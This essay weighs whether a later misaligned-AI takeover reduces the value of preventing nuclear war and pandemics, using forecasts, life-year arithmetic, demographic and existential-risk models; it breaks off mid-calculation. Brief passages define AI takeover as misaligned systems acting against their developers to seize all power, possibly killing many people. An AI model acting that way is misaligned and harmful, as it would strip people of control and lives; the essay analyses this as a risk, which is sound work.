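# The value of preventing nuclear war and pandemics if misaligned AI later takes over

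## Nuclear war, pandemics and AI takeover: the background

Nuclear war and pandemics are the two best-known ways a very large number of people could die within a few months or years, and governments, foundations and researchers have worked for decades to make both less likely. A newer worry is AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world. Misaligned systems pursue aims that their developers and users did not intend and would reject.

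Some people who take the risk of AI takeover seriously conclude that it makes preventing nuclear war and pandemics less valuable. They reason that if misaligned AI takes over in ten years, preventing a nuclear war today protects people only for those ten years, and the same money or career might do more good elsewhere. Whether they are right depends partly on how likely and how deadly nuclear wars and pandemics are, what a takeover would involve, and when AI capable of one might arrive.

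### Global catastrophe, extinction, existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large part of humanity, from which the survivors may recover. How large a part is a matter of convention, and the journal article *Extinction of the human species* (2025) compares two thresholds. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. Two forecasts of "catastrophe" can therefore differ greatly just because one uses a death threshold about eighty times higher than the other.

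Human extinction is the death of everyone. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or another permanent loss of most of the value humanity's future could have had. A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if it killed few people.

How much these distinctions matter depends on whose lives we count. A war that kills 90% of humanity is nearly as bad as one that kills everyone if we count only people alive now (present-generation value), but far less bad if we count everyone who may ever live (long-term value), because the survivors can still have descendants.

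### Nuclear war

Nuclear wars and pandemics would mostly be global catastrophes, and only rarely existential ones. The most careful recent forecast for nuclear war comes from a survey of 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, and the median participant spent nine hours on the answers. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, according to *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a notice from Harvard's Belfer Center. Spread evenly over about twenty years, these estimates give a yearly risk (the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before) of roughly 0.25% for the experts and 0.05% for the superforecasters.

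Estimates for a nuclear war of any size are higher. One published profile, which gathers estimates made since 2000, gives a typical range of 0.25% to 2.5% a year, though its writer suspects that anything above 1% is too high for an average year. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, ran a pilot study on how far forecasters and nuclear experts agree, because the size of their disagreement helps show how uncertain the forecasts are. Only one war has included nuclear explosions, so neither group can check its forecasts against a record, and their disagreement should therefore be very informative.

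The death toll is just as uncertain. A single 800-kiloton warhead, the most common size on Russian long-range missiles, could kill up to about 2 million people in New York. In a larger war, many of the deaths might come later from hunger, if soot from burning cities rose into the upper atmosphere and blocked sunlight. Scientists dispute how severe this "nuclear winter" would be. For a war between India and Pakistan with a hundred 15-kiloton warheads, models by Alan Robock, Brian Toon and their colleagues show 1 to 2°C of cooling that lasts three to ten years. Reisner and colleagues, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, find at most 0.5°C, mostly near the poles. The same profile's estimates fall in between. It gives two billion famine deaths as an upper bound for such a war, with a much lower median guess. It also gives about a 1 in 10 chance that some nuclear war kills more than a tenth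 of humanity by 2100.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with the superforecasters' answer. At a constant yearly risk, their 1% by 2045 becomes about 4% by 2100, and that is for a war that kills more than 10 million people, not 800 million. The experts' 5% becomes about 17%, which is consistent with the profile's 1 in 10 only if most wars that kill more than 10 million people also kill more than 800 million.

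Extinction is far less likely. An 800-kiloton warhead kills nearly everyone within 2.5 kilometres, an area of about 20 square kilometres. The world's urban areas cover about 3.5 million square kilometres, so hitting all of them would take about 175,000 of these warheads. The nine nuclear states have about 12,000 warheads of all sizes. Nuclear winter is a more plausible route to extinction, but one scientist who models it and takes it very seriously put the chance that his group's severe scenario would kill everyone at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

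The profile puts existential risk from nuclear war at around 0.01%. Other published estimates for the next hundred years run from 0.005% to 1%, and the profile attributes the high ones to excessive pessimism about nuclear winter. One analyst calculates a much lower extinction risk of about six in a trillion per year, or less than one in a billion over a century. This range is too wide to put much weight on any single number, but nearly all the estimates imply that a nuclear war would very probably leave survivors.

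### Pandemics

Pandemics happen more often than nuclear wars. Fortune's *Disease forecasters are convinced there's a 27% chance of another COVID-like pandemic* (2023) reported that Airfinity, a London company that sells disease forecasts, put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 by 2033 at 27.5%, or about 3% a year. By 2023, COVID-19 had killed more than a million people in the United States, but far less than a tenth of the world's population.

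The fear of something much worse centres on pathogens that people make or alter. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the median expert's answer as 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model already matched a top-performing group by April 2025. The experts' own reasoning therefore supports a figure closer to 1.5%, unless safeguards lower it, which they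 thought was possible. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI let half of all non-experts make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law made sellers of synthetic DNA screen customers and orders.

The most complete forecasts of the very worst outcomes are older. In 2022 the institute, which studies how to forecast well, ran a tournament with 169 forecasters. Its paper *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* describes the tournament, and *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the median forecasts of pathogen risk up to 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

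| Event | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The experts' median forecasts are about four times the superforecasters' for an engineered catastrophe and a hundred times for extinction. The two groups disagree mostly about how likely such a catastrophe would be to kill everyone: the experts' medians imply a chance of roughly one in three, and the superforecasters' about one in eighty. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an answer between the two to a slightly weaker question, putting the chance that a global biological catastrophe would kill 95% or more of humanity at 7%. That forecast appears on the page for a related question, *By five years after AGI, will an engineered pandemic have infected one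 billion people?* (2024).

### What counts as an AI takeover

People use "takeover" and "loss of control" loosely. Ryan Greenblatt gives one of the more careful definitions in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. AIs take over if they act egregiously against their developer's intentions, without another group of humans controlling them, and end up with effectively all power. They must not have acquired that power through payment or trade with humans in deals they largely kept. The definition therefore excludes a dictator conquering the world with obedient AI, however bad the result, and people selling their power to AIs bit by bit and getting what they bargained for.

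An AI takeover in this sense need not kill anyone. Greenblatt thinks a takeover would probably kill a great many people, about half of those alive on average, but he treats that as a separate question. A takeover that killed no one would still be an existential catastrophe on most views, because humans would lose control over nearly everything that happened afterwards.

People don't always distinguish loss of control from extinction. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes an OpenAI employee who complains that some people say "humanity no longer in control" as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean something milder and more gradual. Mowshowitz also distinguishes several dates that people tend to merge under a single word like "takeover": when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, when AIs are visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead,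 if that happens. These dates could be years apart. Anyone who says that preventing a pandemic saves only the years before a takeover has to specify which date they mean. For people alive now, the natural choice is the date when their lives end or become much worse, which may be much later than the point of no return.

### Three kinds of future

The argument depends on comparing three kinds of future. In the first, AI goes well. People build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and it does broadly what they want. People saved by preventing a pandemic live out their lives, which may be longer and richer than they would be now. In the second, misaligned AI takes over at some point. In the third, transformative AI doesn't arrive for a long time, because progress stalls or governments stop it, and people die at roughly the ages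 they do today. These categories are rough, and a future in which a dictator controls obedient AI doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

Nuclear wars and pandemics may not be equally likely in every AI scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports AI experts' forecasts under different speeds of progress. It defines a catastrophe as an event in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. If AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical work, the median expert sees a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and a 10% chance of one related to AI. If AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, the median estimate for an AI-related catastrophe falls to 2%. Some panellists found it hard to imagine a catastrophe that didn't involve AI in a world of rapid progress, while others thought the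 older dangers were substantial on their own.

The risk of war may also depend on AI. In forecasts by Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, one member made a rough guess that the chance of a war killing over a million people in a single year, within the next ten years, was about 60% if superintelligent AI arrived in that time and 25% if it did not. The forecaster noted that an AI takeover might be hard to tell apart from such a war.

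### When very capable AI might arrive

As of November 2026, forecasts for advanced AI range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because people are forecasting different things. Some forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work humans can do. Others forecast the automation of AI research, which may come first.

The shortest forecasts became shorter that month. METR, which measures AI capabilities, studied progress inside the AI company Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports its finding that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave this as their main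 reason to expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks a takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

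Leaders at Google DeepMind expect AGI only slightly later. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis told interviewers in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away, but by October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). His colleague Shane Legg has raised his estimate of the chance of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported in late November.

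The most distant forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose median date for AGI is 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts, notes that the panel's definition is demanding, since AI must beat a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI.

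Definitions do not explain the whole gap. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's study, and similar forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But eighteen months is a short record for judging a forecast about 2050. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that forecasts of early dates rely on benchmarks, which include only tasks a machine can grade, and that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real, messier work. If he is right, the forecasts of 2027 and 2028 are too early, perhaps by years. If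 AI does take over, a nuclear war or pandemic today could plausibly precede it by one year or by more than twenty.

### Expected value

Expected value is the usual way to compare choices under uncertainty. It is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* applies this method to epidemics started by a lone attacker. If AI made such attacks easier in certain ways, the yearly chance of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the paper equates with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, since 0.0085 × 1.4 million is about 12,000, though most years would have no such epidemic. When we don't know which kind of future is coming, the expected value of preventing a catastrophe is likewise the sum of the value of prevention in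 each kind of future multiplied by the probability of that future.

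## The argument that prevention saves only the years before takeover

The argument that prevention is worth little in a takeover world, meaning a future in which misaligned AI takes over, has four premises:

1. The takeover comes at a set date, T years from now.
2. Preventing the catastrophe does not change the takeover.
3. Nothing after the takeover depends on whether anyone prevented the catastrophe.
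4. The years between now and the takeover are worth little.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that prevention saves only the years before the takeover. If a war today would change neither the takeover nor anything after it, the war can change only the time in between. Someone can accept this and still deny that those years are worth little.

Ten more years of life for a billion people before a takeover is an enormous benefit by the standards of almost any other project. It is small only compared with what prevention would achieve if no takeover came, or with something better that the same money could buy. The first comparison is easier to quantify. The share of value kept is the value of preventing a catastrophe if a takeover comes, divided by the value of preventing it if none does.

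Here, T is the date when a takeover ends or ruins people's lives, not the date when AIs gain power. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, an analysis of how advanced AI might turn out, Growiec and Prettner (2026) distinguish extinction immediately after a takeover from extinction later, for example once the AI has gained some new capability. Premise 3 is easy to accept if everyone dies at the takeover, but it needs a separate defence if some people survive.

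### Who makes the argument

The argument appears mostly in informal posts and conversations among people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Will Aldred wrote one of the clearest short versions in a note on the Effective Altruism Forum, after a research fellow asked him why AI arriving sooner would make work on nuclear risk less important. He answered that there would be less time for nuclear weapons to wipe people out, and that the same was true of asteroids, engineered pandemics and every other such danger.

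He illustrated this with a 0.5% yearly risk of nuclear conflict. If transformative AI is 50 years away, the chance of a nuclear conflict before it arrives is 1 − 0.995^50, or 22%. If it is 15 years away, the chance is 1 − 0.995^15, or 7%. He treated each year's risk as independent and counted the years until AI would arrive if no nuclear conflict happened.

Aldred's cut-off is transformative AI, whether it goes well or badly, so his claim is broader than one about takeover. It assumes that the world after transformative AI will be so different that today's nuclear risk no longer applies. Michael Aird, whose conversations with Aldred inspired the note, agreed with nearly all of it but doubted this assumption. He thought it was at least 50% likely to be at least roughly true, but not 99% likely to be almost entirely true.

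Aird's reason was that countries, religions and political systems from before the Industrial Revolution lasted for decades or centuries after it. People who campaigned for democracy or against slavery before the Industrial Revolution also changed the world after it, probably in ways they could have predicted would be good. He suspected that some people who expect AI soon dismiss too much work because they assume that nothing done now can affect the world after transformative AI except by changing how AI arrives.

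Nuclear weapons are a similar example. Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that by the end of the century humanity would have died out, fallen back into barbarism, or united under one government with a monopoly on major weapons. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, an essay from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, points out that none of this happened, and that older work on conventional weapons, diplomacy and treaties still mattered in the nuclear age.

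These examples are much better evidence about transformative AI in general than about takeover. Democracy outlived the Industrial Revolution because people still ran their countries afterwards, and after a takeover they would not. So Aird's doubt mostly concerns futures in which AI goes well. A takeover would probably be a sharp break with the past, unless the AIs left people alive with some of their institutions in place.

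A stronger version of the argument is that AI makes work in other areas useless, or nearly so. In the essay, Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigation Team says this view is increasingly common. They heard it at a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area from people who had come to doubt their own projects, and they have also heard potential funders question the value of work outside AI. In their reconstruction, the value of the future depends on how the arrival of advanced AI goes, so the only effective thing to do is to make it go well, and only direct work on AI safety and alignment does that.

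This version is much easier to attack than the four premises, because it also requires AI safety work to succeed where other work fails. Someone could accept the four premises but think AI safety work is hopeless, in which case giving a billion people a few more years might be the best achievable outcome.

The team also objects that AI is not special in this respect. A worldwide nuclear war would make most of today's work pointless too, but few people conclude that everyone should drop everything except preventing one. The team argues that the two threats differ in degree, and cites Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* of a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years and a 1 in 1,000 chance from nuclear weapons. I think this objection works against people who treat a merely possible takeover as if it were certain. It doesn't work against the four premises,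 which assume that a takeover is certain.

### Two effects of a nearer takeover

If takeover comes sooner, there are fewer years in which a catastrophe can strike, and each person saved has fewer years left to live. People often treat these effects as one. Aldred's calculation covers only the drop in the number of years in which a war could start.

Something that protects people only briefly can benefit them for decades. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities essay overlooked this in arguing that AI should not affect anyone's willingness to pay for insecticide-treated bed nets unless it arrives within about four years, because a net lasts only about three. A net would do its whole job before a takeover in ten years, but a child it saved from malaria would get fewer than ten of the 60 more years they might otherwise have lived.

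The opposite omission is also possible. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, a forum post addressed to people who prioritize the near future, concentrates on benefits that a nearer AGI would cut off. It describes "slow" interventions, which keep producing value for many years, such as schooling that raises later earnings or a better animal welfare law. If AGI were a year away and none of those benefits lasted beyond it, money should go to whatever does the most good within the year. According to the post, the majority of the most cost-effective projects that neartermists support are slow.

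The benefit of saving a life also comes slowly, with only a small part of it in the first year. A vaccine that prevents a pandemic next spring therefore loses most of its value if takeover comes in three years, even though the pandemic is no less likely.

Having fewer years of risk before takeover, by contrast, matters mostly for lasting protection. A disarmament treaty reduces risk every year that it holds, so an earlier takeover makes some of its protection useless. For the same reason, a researcher who compared AI safety work with preparing emergency foods for a nuclear winter counted only about twenty years of nuclear risk.

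### The combined result

Both effects reduce the value of lasting protection, and a simple calculation shows by how much. The unit is the life-year, one year lived by one person. Suppose a catastrophe would kill K people, its yearly risk is h, takeover comes in T years, and a project removes the risk completely, starting today.

In any one year the project saves h × K lives on average. Someone it saves t years from now lives until the takeover, and so gains T − t years. The number of years gained falls steadily from T, for a person saved today, to zero, for a person saved on the eve of the takeover. Its average is T/2. Over T years the project therefore saves

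h × K × T × T/2 = h × K × T²/2 life-years.

This is the integral of h × K × (T − t) from t = 0 to t = T. The table shows the result, assuming Aldred's yearly risk of 0.5% and a catastrophe that would kill 1 billion people.

| Years to takeover | Chance the catastrophe comes first | Average years lost per victim | Expected life-years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 63 million |
| 10 | 5% | 5 | 250 million |
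| 20 | 10% | 10 | 1 billion |
| 40 | 20% | 20 | 4 billion |

If the time to takeover halves, the chance of a catastrophe before takeover halves, and so does the average number of years a victim loses. Prevention therefore saves a quarter as many life-years, rather than half as many, which is what counting only the dangerous years would give.

The absolute numbers in the table are probably too high. They are based on a 0.5% yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills a billion people, which adds up to about 31% by 2100. That is roughly three times the nuclear-risk profile's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of a nuclear war that kills more than a tenth of humanity. A yearly risk of 0.14% would match that estimate, and with takeover in ten years it gives 70 million life-years instead of 250 million. The superforecasters' yearly risk of about 0.05%, for a war that kills 10 million people, gives only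 250,000 life-years, though their question also included larger wars.

The formula also simplifies in several ways, some of which matter more than others.

- It ignores the fact that a catastrophe in year 2 leaves fewer people for one in year 8 to kill. Counting at most one catastrophe, the exact result is K × [T − (1 − e^(−hT))/h], or 246 million life-years for T = 10 and 967 million for T = 20. The error is tiny at risks this low.
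- It works only when T is shorter than a normal remaining life. Beyond that, old age ends people's lives before the takeover does, and T²/2 overstates the gain.
- It treats the yearly risk as constant. AI may well make engineered pandemics more likely as it improves, so the risk may be highest just before the takeover, when each person saved has the least time left. If the same total risk rises steadily from zero, T²/2 becomes T²/3, and the ten-year figure falls from 250 million to 167 million. A rising risk is worth as much to remove as a constant one only if it adds up to half as much again.
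- It assumes that the project works completely and at once. A project that removes a fifth of the risk saves a fifth as many life-years. One that takes d years to start working saves h × K × (T − d)²/2, so a five-year delay before a takeover in ten years loses three quarters of the value. Large cuts in nuclear arsenals, or better air filters in most of the world's buildings, could easily take that long.
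- It uses a single known date. If the takeover is equally likely to come in 5 years or in 25, the average wait is 15 years, for which the formula gives about 560 million life-years. But the average of the results for 5 and 25 years is about 810 million. Because T enters as a square, the later dates count for more, and a calculation based on the average date understates the value of prevention.

I think delay is the most important of these in practice. A project that needs several years to have any effect can lose nearly all its value if misaligned AI takes over, while one that works this year loses much less.

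### The standing example

If a single catastrophe is about to happen, a later takeover reduces the value of preventing it only by removing the years after the takeover. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 1 billion people now, each with about 40 years left to live, and the takeover would come in ten years. Without the takeover, prevention would save 1 billion × 40 = 40 billion life-years. With the takeover, it would save 1 billion × 10 = 10 billion, which is 10/40, or 0.25, of the value.

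In general, the share is T/L when T is smaller than L, the number of years each person has left. The size and probability of the catastrophe cancel out, so people who disagree about how likely a nuclear war is can still agree on the share. The real share would be slightly lower than 0.25, because some of the billion would have died within ten years anyway.

The date of takeover matters much more. Growiec and Prettner list published arrival dates for transformative AI, which they define as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. The dates are 2027 in two well-known scenarios, 2032 in a Metaculus forecast, 2033 and 2040 in models based on computing power, and 2047 in a survey of AI researchers. If takeover happened when transformative AI arrived and killed everyone, the share of value kept would be about 0.03 for 2027, 0.15 for 2032, 0.35 for 2040 and 0.5 for 2047.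 If takeover happened some years later, all of these shares would be higher.

For lasting protection, the share of value kept is smaller than T/L. Suppose a project permanently ends the yearly risk of the catastrophe, and count only present-generation value. Without a takeover, everyone lives another 40 years instead of ten, and the project saves h × K × L²/2 life-years, which is the 4 billion in the last row of the table above. With a takeover in ten years, it saves 250 million. The share kept is (T/L)², which is 1/16, or about 0.06.

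A takeover in ten years removes three quarters of the value of stopping a war that is about to start, and about 94% of the value of ending the risk of war permanently. For most real projects the loss falls between these figures, because they reduce the risk for a few years and then lapse or need more money.

Another commenter on the Rethink Priorities essay proposed a moderate version of the argument, in which transformative AI cuts the value of other work by perhaps 50 to 90%. The arithmetic here fits that range fairly well, but partly by coincidence, since the commenter was considering all the ways AI could change the world, including good ones. The team replied that a flat discount would be as crude as dismissing other work entirely, because AI might also worsen some problems and so make present work on them more valuable. I agree that one discount for everything would be a mistake, if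 only because the share of value kept depends so much on the date of takeover and how long the protection lasts.

### The same arithmetic in demography

Demographers have a similar puzzle, which Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make if Cancer Were Eradicated*, calls the Taeuber paradox, after Conrad Taeuber, who drew attention to it. When Keyfitz wrote, cancer killed about 350,000 Americans a year, and a cure would have cut total deaths the next year by nearly 18%. But at the death rates of 1964, it would have added only 2.265 years, or about 3%, to the life expectancy of American men, because people who no longer died of cancer would die of heart disease or something else, often not much later.

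Keyfitz argues that the benefit of removing a cause of death depends on how long the people it would have killed then live before something else kills them. He rejects the extreme conclusion that a cure would make no difference because everyone dies of something. Ending tuberculosis and deaths in childbirth lengthened lives considerably, because these killed people who were otherwise decades from death. Cancer struck only about ten years earlier than heart disease, so curing it would add fewer years. In a takeover world, the takeover is the next cause of death, and it comes at the same moment for everyone. Saving a billion people of every age from an earlier catastrophe would therefore be like curing cancer in elderly patients with weak hearts, because each person would gain only the years until takeover.

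The connection is also mathematical. For each cause of death, Keyfitz derives a number, H, that gives the percentage by which life expectancy rises when deaths from that cause fall by 1%. To calculate H, he takes the negative natural logarithm of the chance of surviving to each age if that were the only cause of death, then averages the results over all ages, weighting each age by the share of people still alive.

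The same method works for a catastrophe before a takeover. If each of K people has a yearly chance h of dying in the catastrophe, the chance of surviving it to year a is e^(−ha), and the negative logarithm of that is h × a. Nearly everyone lives until the takeover in year T, so the negative logarithm averages h × T/2 over the years from now to T. Removing the risk therefore raises remaining life expectancy, which is about T years, by a fraction hT/2. That is h × T²/2 years per person, and multiplying by K gives the formula derived above. With a yearly risk of 0.5% and ten years to go, each person gains 2.5% of ten years, or about three months.

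Keyfitz's calculation assumes that the causes of death are independent. He thinks this makes his results an upper limit, since people saved from cancer are probably frailer than average and more likely to die of something else. The corresponding assumption in the takeover argument is premise 2, that prevention does not change the takeover. But we can't assume that the takeover argument's result is an upper limit, since preventing a war could bring a takeover closer or delay it.

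### Thorstad's model of existential risk

The philosopher David Thorstad found a related result for existential catastrophes. In *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023), he challenges the common view that the more danger humanity is in, the more valuable it is to reduce the danger. He starts with a simple model from Toby Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk, r, of an existential catastrophe. In this model, every existential catastrophe is extinction, after which there is no more value.

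The chance that humanity survives i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + ...], which equals v(1 − r)/r. The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and almost a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose that an action cuts the risk in this century alone by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − (1 − f)r, and the later centuries stay the same. The expected value of the future becomes v × [1 − (1 − f)r]/r. Subtracting the old value leaves

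v/r × [1 − (1 − f)r − (1 − r)] = v/r × fr = fv.

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of one century's value, however high the risk r is. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future humanity can expect afterwards is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century's value, v.

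This result looks like the takeover argument, but it needs a small change before it applies. When most of the total risk comes from AI, work on nuclear war removes a fixed number of percentage points from the total, rather than a fixed fraction of it, and leaves the AI risk unchanged. *High risk, low reward* gives the value of lowering the risk by f in absolute terms as fv/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the total risk per century. Removing 0.1 percentage points of nuclear risk is therefore worth 5% of a century's value if the total risk is 2% per century, but only 0.5% if it is 20%. Reducing nuclear risk is worth less when an AI catastrophe is more likely, because the people saved are less likely to have a long future.

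Thorstad also considers the case where the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth half of the present century's value if the risk is 20% per century, and 500 times that value if the risk is 0.02%. Growth makes prevention more valuable, but it also means that a high background risk reduces that value more.

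The result changes if the risk later falls. On the "time of perils" view, humanity faces high risk now but will be much safer if it gets through the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and 0.1% in every later one. By Thorstad's formula for this case, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 20 centuries' value, 200 times as much as when the risk stays at 20% forever.

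Critics of Thorstad rely on this possibility. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that his result holds only if the chance of ever reducing the risk to almost zero is itself almost zero, which is very hard to justify. In the example above, even a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% would make the cut worth about two centuries' value instead of a tenth of a century's. I find this objection convincing as a point about expected value, but it makes the answer depend heavily on a probability that nobody knows well.

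In the version of the time of perils most common among people worried about AI, the later safety depends on AI itself. A separate Rethink Priorities report describes the view that aligned AI would remove most other dangers, and that without it some catastrophe would probably kill everyone or permanently limit what humanity could achieve. The report breaks this view into 18 smaller claims and concludes that it is reasonable to assign the view a low probability. One of the claims is that other risks, such as engineered pandemics, don't end humanity before anyone builds aligned AI.

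On this view, preventing an extinction-level war or pandemic is extremely valuable if aligned AI follows, and worth very little if misaligned AI takes over. Cutting this century's extinction risk from 20% to 18% is worth about 20 centuries' value in the hopeful case above. If a takeover ended everything in ten years, the same reduction would save at most 2% of a tenth of a century's value, or 10,000 times less. The 0.25 in the standing example is a share of present-generation value, but the share of long-term value could be far smaller for the rare catastrophes that would kill everyone.

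## What the years before takeover are worth to people alive now

In the running example, a catastrophe would kill a billion people ten years before a takeover, so preventing it saves 10 billion life-years. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimates that disease and injury worldwide take away a little under 3 billion healthy life-years each year. Preventing the catastrophe would therefore gain people as many years as eliminating all disease and injury for more than three years. That makes the fourth premise, that the years before the takeover are worth little, very hard to accept if "little" means little in itself.

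But the standing catastrophe is certain to happen unless someone prevents it, and real risks are much smaller. If the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.14%, which fits the nuclear-risk profile, ending that risk today would save an expected 70 million life-years before a takeover in ten years. Disease will take nearly 30 billion life-years in the same decade.

Ending a single disease, such as malaria, makes a better comparison. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, mostly young children in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *Our Top Charities* (2025), a list from GiveWell, which searches for the charities that do the most good per dollar. By the formula for lasting protection, ending malaria today would save 600,000 × 10²/2 = 30 million life-years before the takeover. Ending the risk of nuclear war would then be worth more than twice as much as ending malaria. But at the superforecasters'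 yearly risk of 0.05%, and counting only 10 million deaths per war, it would be worth less than a hundredth as much as ending malaria. So the years before a takeover can be worth a lot, but how much of that value prevention secures depends on the size of the risk and the price of reducing it.

### A cost-benefit case that leaves out the far future

Longtermists, who care especially about humanity's long-term future, often argue for preventing catastrophes for the sake of people who might otherwise never be born. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that democratic governments can't use this reasoning. Many voters don't think it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed, and a government that did think so would have to impose extreme burdens on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley propose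 that governments instead add up what citizens would pay for a lower risk of death and compare the total with the cost, as American agencies already do for road safety and pollution.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their probabilities for the next hundred years mostly from Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 17%. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is 1.85% per decade. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so if a catastrophe happens before then, each person's chance of dying in it is at least 5/9. Allowing for people who die of something else first, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe in the next decade, roughly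 ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

More than half of this risk comes from AI. Excluding AI, the same method gives about 8% per century and 0.8% per decade. The nuclear part may also be too high, because it treats every full-scale war as one that kills 5 billion people. Shulman and Thornley rely on an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would starve 5.5 billion people on average, and Shulman's own estimate is lower, though still in the billions. But Ord's 3% counts only engineered pandemics that would permanently ruin humanity's future, so it leaves out any that would kill 5 billion people and let the rest recover.

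Shulman and Thornley's package of measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The itemised costs come to about $320 billion. About $300 billion of that goes on pandemics, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, while nuclear risk and AI get up to $10 billion each. Shulman and Thornley claim that the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They argue that, across a large set of imagined worlds that fit everything we know about ours, it would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. But no model supports either figure, and if the package worked only on nuclear war and pandemics, a 0.1-point cut would remove about an eighth of the decade's risk from those two.

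The other ingredient is the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Agencies estimate such sums by asking people, or by observing how much extra pay they want for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 is $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest:

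- A cut of 0.1 percentage points, multiplied by 5/9 and by 330 million Americans, saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Agencies discount future benefits, and the highest rate they use is 7% a year. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, it is worth $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰, or $646 billion.

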